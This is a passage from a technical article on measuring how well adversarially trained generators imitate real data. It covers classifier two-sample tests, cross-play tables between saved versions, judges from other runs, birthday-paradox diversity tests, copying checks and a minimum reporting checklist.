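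2. Shuffle the items and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test items.
5. Calculate how often guessing would produce an accuracy at least that high.

If the imitation is perfect, each verdict is like a coin toss, and the judge's accuracy on *n* test items has a standard deviation of 1 / (2√*n*). With 1,000 items that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52.6% or more is significant at the 5% level. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a judge with a true accuracy of 55% would reach significance about 94% of the time with 1,000 test items, but only 41% of the time with 200. Keeping more items for testing leaves fewer for training, and a flexible classifier needs many training examples.

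The genuine items should be ones the developer withheld from co-training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the original discriminator may have become a poor judge by fitting to particular artefacts of its generator, so a new discriminator trained on new data can produce a different result.

The new judges should vary in size. If the original discriminator is right 50% of the time, and three new judges of increasing size are right 52%, 61% and 72% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 0.44, and a still larger judge might reveal a larger distance. New judges no larger than the original may not be enough, because Arora and colleagues' result on discriminators of limited size applies to every setting of such a network's weights, including any that retraining could find.

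Choosing the judge with the best test score would exaggerate that judge's accuracy. *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026), a particle physics study, avoids this by using 60% of the events to train each classifier, 20% to choose the best version and a separate 20% to measure the result. It also trains a classifier to separate two random halves of the real data, which gives a baseline for a perfect generator. This is the same idea as Li and colleagues' task with two sets of human dialogues. If a classifier beats chance on such a test by more than luck would explain, something is wrong with the procedure.

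The new judges need a known-answer check too, such as an imitator saved early in training.

New judges can also be too accurate to be useful for ranking imitators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained many image generators for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. Classifiers that worked directly on the pixels detected every generator's images almost perfectly, however good they looked. All the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then converted each image into features from a network that had learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. With these features, the tests separated better generators from worse ones, but a score near chance would show only that the generated and real images matched in those features. They also suggest comparing how a classifier's accuracy changes during training, since two imitators may both end up detectable even though one takes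 much longer to detect.

Many studies report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a judge rates a random genuine item as more genuine than a random imitation. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that a judge's AUC can't exceed that of the best possible judge or fall below one minus that value. If the best possible AUC is 0.9, an actual judge could score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.5.

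Researchers disagree about how to interpret a classifier result near chance. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) concludes that the generator reproduces the data well if a classifier does no better than guessing. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) allows that the classifier may instead have failed to learn the relevant differences. The second interpretation is safer unless the same kind of classifier has detected comparable differences elsewhere.

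### Cross-play between saved versions

New judges measure the final imitator but don't show whether it improved during training. To find that out, the developer has to save the imitator and the judge at regular intervals during training and later test every saved imitator with every saved judge.

Suppose the judge labels single items, the current imitator always has a fool rate of 50% against the current judge, and the earlier rating model holds. The developer saves a copy of both in March and again in June. If each gained 2 units of log-odds in between, the June imitator is 2 units ahead of the March judge and has a fool rate of 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²), or 88%, against it. The March imitator is 2 units behind the June judge, so its fool rate is 12%.

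| Between March and June | June imitator, March judge | March imitator, June judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both gained 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Neither changed | 50% | 50% |
| Both lost 2 | 12% | 88% |

The three histories that look identical in the training scores are now easy to tell apart. The judges must also label genuine items so that the developer doesn't mistake a change in the judges' criterion for a gain in skill.

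The 88% won't appear in a three-party test if the old judge only overlooks slips and never misreads them. In the earlier example, the chatbot went from mastering two of the ten subjects to mastering eight. The old judge recognises none of the new chatbot's remaining slips, so it guesses and the fool rate is 50%. The new judge, if it has forgotten nothing, catches the old chatbot on six subjects and guesses on the other four, so the fool rate is 20%. In this format, most of the evidence of progress comes from games between old imitators and new judges.

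Cycling produces a different table. Suppose people write a third of their messages formally, a third casually and a third as jokes. The chatbot uses one style at a time, in that order, and then starts again. Each judge learns from the current chatbot and the previous one, so it rejects both of their styles. The fool rates are:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Judge 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
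| Imitators 1 and 4 (formal) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitators 2 and 5 (casual) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitators 3 and 6 (jokes) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All six imitators have an average fool rate of 33%, so a single rating would score them equally and predict a 33% fool rate in every game. The actual rates are all 0% or 100%. We can tell this run from one in which nothing changed by looking at the stripes in the table, but not by looking at the rating.

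Comparing only neighbouring versions would be even more misleading. Imitator 2 always fools Judge 1, and Judge 2 always catches Imitator 1. Every later pair of neighbours gives the same results, so both sides appear to be improving rapidly. The cycle becomes visible only when Judge 3 is tested on Imitator 1 and accepts everything it writes.

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) ran cross-play on a GAN that generated images of house numbers. They saved 20 versions of the generator and 20 of the discriminator from one training run. In each match, a discriminator labelled one batch of generated images and one batch of real ones. The generator won a point for every wrong label, so a discriminator couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

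Olsson and colleagues summarised the matches by each generator's average win rate and by its rating under Glicko2, a chess rating system that also estimates how uncertain each rating is. Both measures rose during training in much the same way as a score from a separate classifier of house numbers. When the researchers left out matches between distant versions to save computing time, the win rate stopped being informative, but the ratings still followed the generator's improvement.

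That shortcut worked because the generator really was improving. In the three-style cycle, leaving out matches between distant versions would remove the evidence of cycling, and the ratings would climb indefinitely. A developer who wants to save time should still keep at least a sample of those matches.

Cross-play also fails when the saved judges have stopped working. Olsson and colleagues also trained a GAN on a simple statistical distribution, which the generator had mastered by about iteration 8,000. Discriminators from that point on could not usefully judge even much earlier generators. In a cross-play table, such a judge's column shows no trend from the worst imitator to the best. The researchers replaced these judges with discriminators from a Chekhov GAN, in which each side trains against several past opponents (ten in this case). Those discriminators could still judge the early generators,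 and their ratings matched the generator's true accuracy more closely.

Cycling and forgetting are still practical concerns with language models. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model against a discriminator that compares its answers with human ones, and describes both problems as common in adversarial training. It tries to reduce them by training the discriminator on a mix of recent and older answers. The stored older answers can also supply some of the material for cross-play.

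### Judges from other training runs

All the judges from one run may share a blind spot, such as the double spaces in the earlier example, and cross-play within that run can't reveal it. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) therefore lists testing against opponents from other repetitions of the experiment as one way to measure progress. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) uses a fixed reference set for the same purpose with language-model agents whose prompts evolve through competition.

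Im, Kim and colleagues (2016) proposed an early method for GANs in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*. Two models swap opponents, so that each generator faces the other's discriminator. Two ratios then decide the winner:

test ratio = judge 1's error on real test images / judge 2's error on them

sample ratio = generator 2's fool rate with judge 1 / generator 1's fool rate with judge 2.

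If the test ratio is close to 1, generator 1 wins when the sample ratio is below 1, and generator 2 wins when it is above 1. If the test ratio isn't close to 1, the result is a tie, because one discriminator may have fitted its training data too closely.

Im and colleagues compared versions of their generator that drew an image in one, three or five steps. On photographs of churches, the three-step version clearly beat the one-step version, with a test ratio of 0.95 and a sample ratio of 13.68. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they also said the five-step version beat the one-step version, although the test ratio was 1.29 and the sample ratio 1.011. The two fool rates differed by about 1%, while the judges' errors on real images differed by 29%. Under a strict reading of the rule, that was a tie. *CapsuleGAN* (2018) later applied the rule more carefully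 and declared a tie on CIFAR-10 when the test ratio, calculated from accuracy instead of error, was 0.72.

Two judges can perform equally well on real images but differ in how well they catch imitations. Suppose both reject 10% of real images, but one generator's images fool judge 1 10% of the time and judge 2 70% of the time. If both models use that generator, the test ratio is 1 and the sample ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or 0.14. Model 1 wins easily even though the generators are identical, because its judge is better. The developer can guard against this by also giving both judges the same third set of imitations and comparing their error rates on it.

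Olsson and colleagues' tournament does this on a larger scale by testing every generator against every participating discriminator. They entered six image models that differed in design, along with a "generator" that supplied real images. Discriminators from three of the models acted as judges. The real images came first, as they should, whereas a score from a separate classifier had ranked one model's images above them. The tournament ratings also largely agreed with the researchers' own impression of the samples.

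The real images provide a check on the judges. If an imitator had been rated clearly higher than the real images, the judges would have been misreading something. In this tournament the best generators were rated close to the real images, but Olsson and colleagues suspected that the discriminators were worse at telling real images from generated ones than those in an earlier version of the experiment, where the gap in ratings was wider.

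Their test with damaged photographs gives another reason for caution. The discriminators strongly rejected images with added noise, perhaps because early generators produce similar noise. But they penalised photographs completely covered by black rectangles only slightly more than photographs that were too light. A discriminator learns to classify items as closer to the genuine examples or to the imitations it has seen, and its training doesn't require it to reject items unlike either.

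Judges from other runs are also unpredictable with unfamiliar imitators. *Decay-Region Group Delay as a Forensic Cue for AI-Generated Impulsive Sounds* (2026) tested classifiers on sound generators that were absent from their training data. One classifier had an AUC of 0.918 on Stable Audio and 0.457 on AudioLDM2. Someone who used only this classifier would have concluded that AudioLDM2 was almost perfect, but other classifiers reached AUCs of up to 0.714 on the same sounds.

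Tournament ratings are only relative, so a developer who wants to rate a new model on a published scale needs the original competitors and may have to run up to two matches for each of them. Publishing the saved versions of those competitors is therefore as important as publishing the ratings. Olsson and colleagues note that people could also serve as judges, which would put human and machine judges on the same scale.

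*Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) used Glicko2 ratings to decide which generators and discriminators would reproduce. Like a fool rate in training, a rating is no longer independent evidence of quality once training selects for it. The developer then needs judges that played no part in the selection.

### Variety and copying

An imitator can pass all the tests so far while producing far too few different items, because most of the judges see one item at a time. The birthday-paradox test measures variety directly. Its name comes from the fact that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. In the same way, an imitator with *N* equally likely outputs should repeat itself within roughly √*N* items. For a sample of *s* items,

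chance of at least one duplicate ≈ 1 − exp(−*s*² / 2*N*).

Arora and Zhang (2017) applied this to image generators in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, and Arora, Risteski and Zhang developed the work further in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* The tester generates a sample, has a program find the 20 most similar pairs, and looks through them for duplicates. The tester repeats this with new samples of different sizes to find the size at which duplicates appear half the time. People inspecting the pairs decide only whether two images are the same, not whether either is genuine.

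For a standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, that size was about 400 images. Arora and Zhang square it to get a rough upper limit of 160,000 different faces, while the formula gives about 115,000. Both figures are smaller than the training collection and far smaller than the number of possible photographs of faces. For ALI, a different kind of GAN, the size was about 1,000 images, which suggests up to a million faces. For another GAN, trained on CIFAR-10, it was only 50 images of cars or frogs, or about 2,500 different ones by the same squaring rule.

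The duplicates didn't closely resemble any image in the training data, so the generators were not simply copying. In a rough experiment with discriminators of eight sizes, the variety of the generated images increased almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. That fits the theory that a small discriminator can't force a generator to produce varied images.

These generators are now old. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) tested a successor and found duplicates in batches of 250 images, which suggests that it could produce about 60,000 different faces. That is three times the size of its training set but less than Arora and Zhang's estimate for the standard GAN. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the 2018 study searched for similar pairs with a face-recognition program, while Arora and Zhang compared pixels. A better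 search finds more duplicates and so lowers the estimate.

Duplicates can also come from uneven probabilities. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats, a sample of 20 will probably contain a duplicate even if the generator can produce an enormous number of images. Arora and Zhang regard this unevenness as a fault too, but it makes the squared sample size a poor estimate of variety. The test also works badly with blurred images, because people can't tell whether two of them are the same. An absence of duplicates isn't evidence of quality, since a program that produced random dots would never repeat itself.

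With text, the developer has to run the same test on text written by people. People often send "OK, thanks", so a chatbot that never repeated a message would be less like them. Duplicates are a sign of trouble when they appear in much smaller samples from the chatbot than from people. The EvoBot study used a simpler measure, the share of distinct words and phrases in each version's tweets.

Copying from the training data needs its own test. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) uses a judge that labels each item genuine or imitation to match the most similar other item. With a perfect imitation and large samples, this judge is right about half the time. If the imitator has memorised the training data and reproduces every item once, each genuine item and its copy are each other's nearest neighbours, so the judge is always wrong. Accuracy well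 below 50% on the training data therefore suggests copying. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend comparing the imitations with both the training data and new genuine data, since an imitator that hasn't copied should get similar results with each.

### The minimum to report

A report on a co-trained imitator should contain at least:

- the version tested, its settings, how the developer chose it, and how many training runs there were, including failed ones
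- the original discriminator's score on each known-answer task, with the score for guessing
- the accuracy of every new judge on held-out items, with its size, the number of training and test items, a confidence interval, and its results on two sets of genuine items and on an early imitator
- the full cross-play table, with errors on genuine and imitated items listed separately
- results with judges from at least one other run, and those judges' results on a shared set of imitations
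- the sample size at which duplicates appear, for the imitator and for genuine material, and the result of a test for copying
- fool rates with human judges, and the rate at which they call genuine items genuine, if the report makes any claim about people.

The claim should specify the judges, as in "No new judge of up to 100 million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples, was reliably right more than 52% of the time". Another researcher can check such a claim and perhaps overturn it with a better judge.
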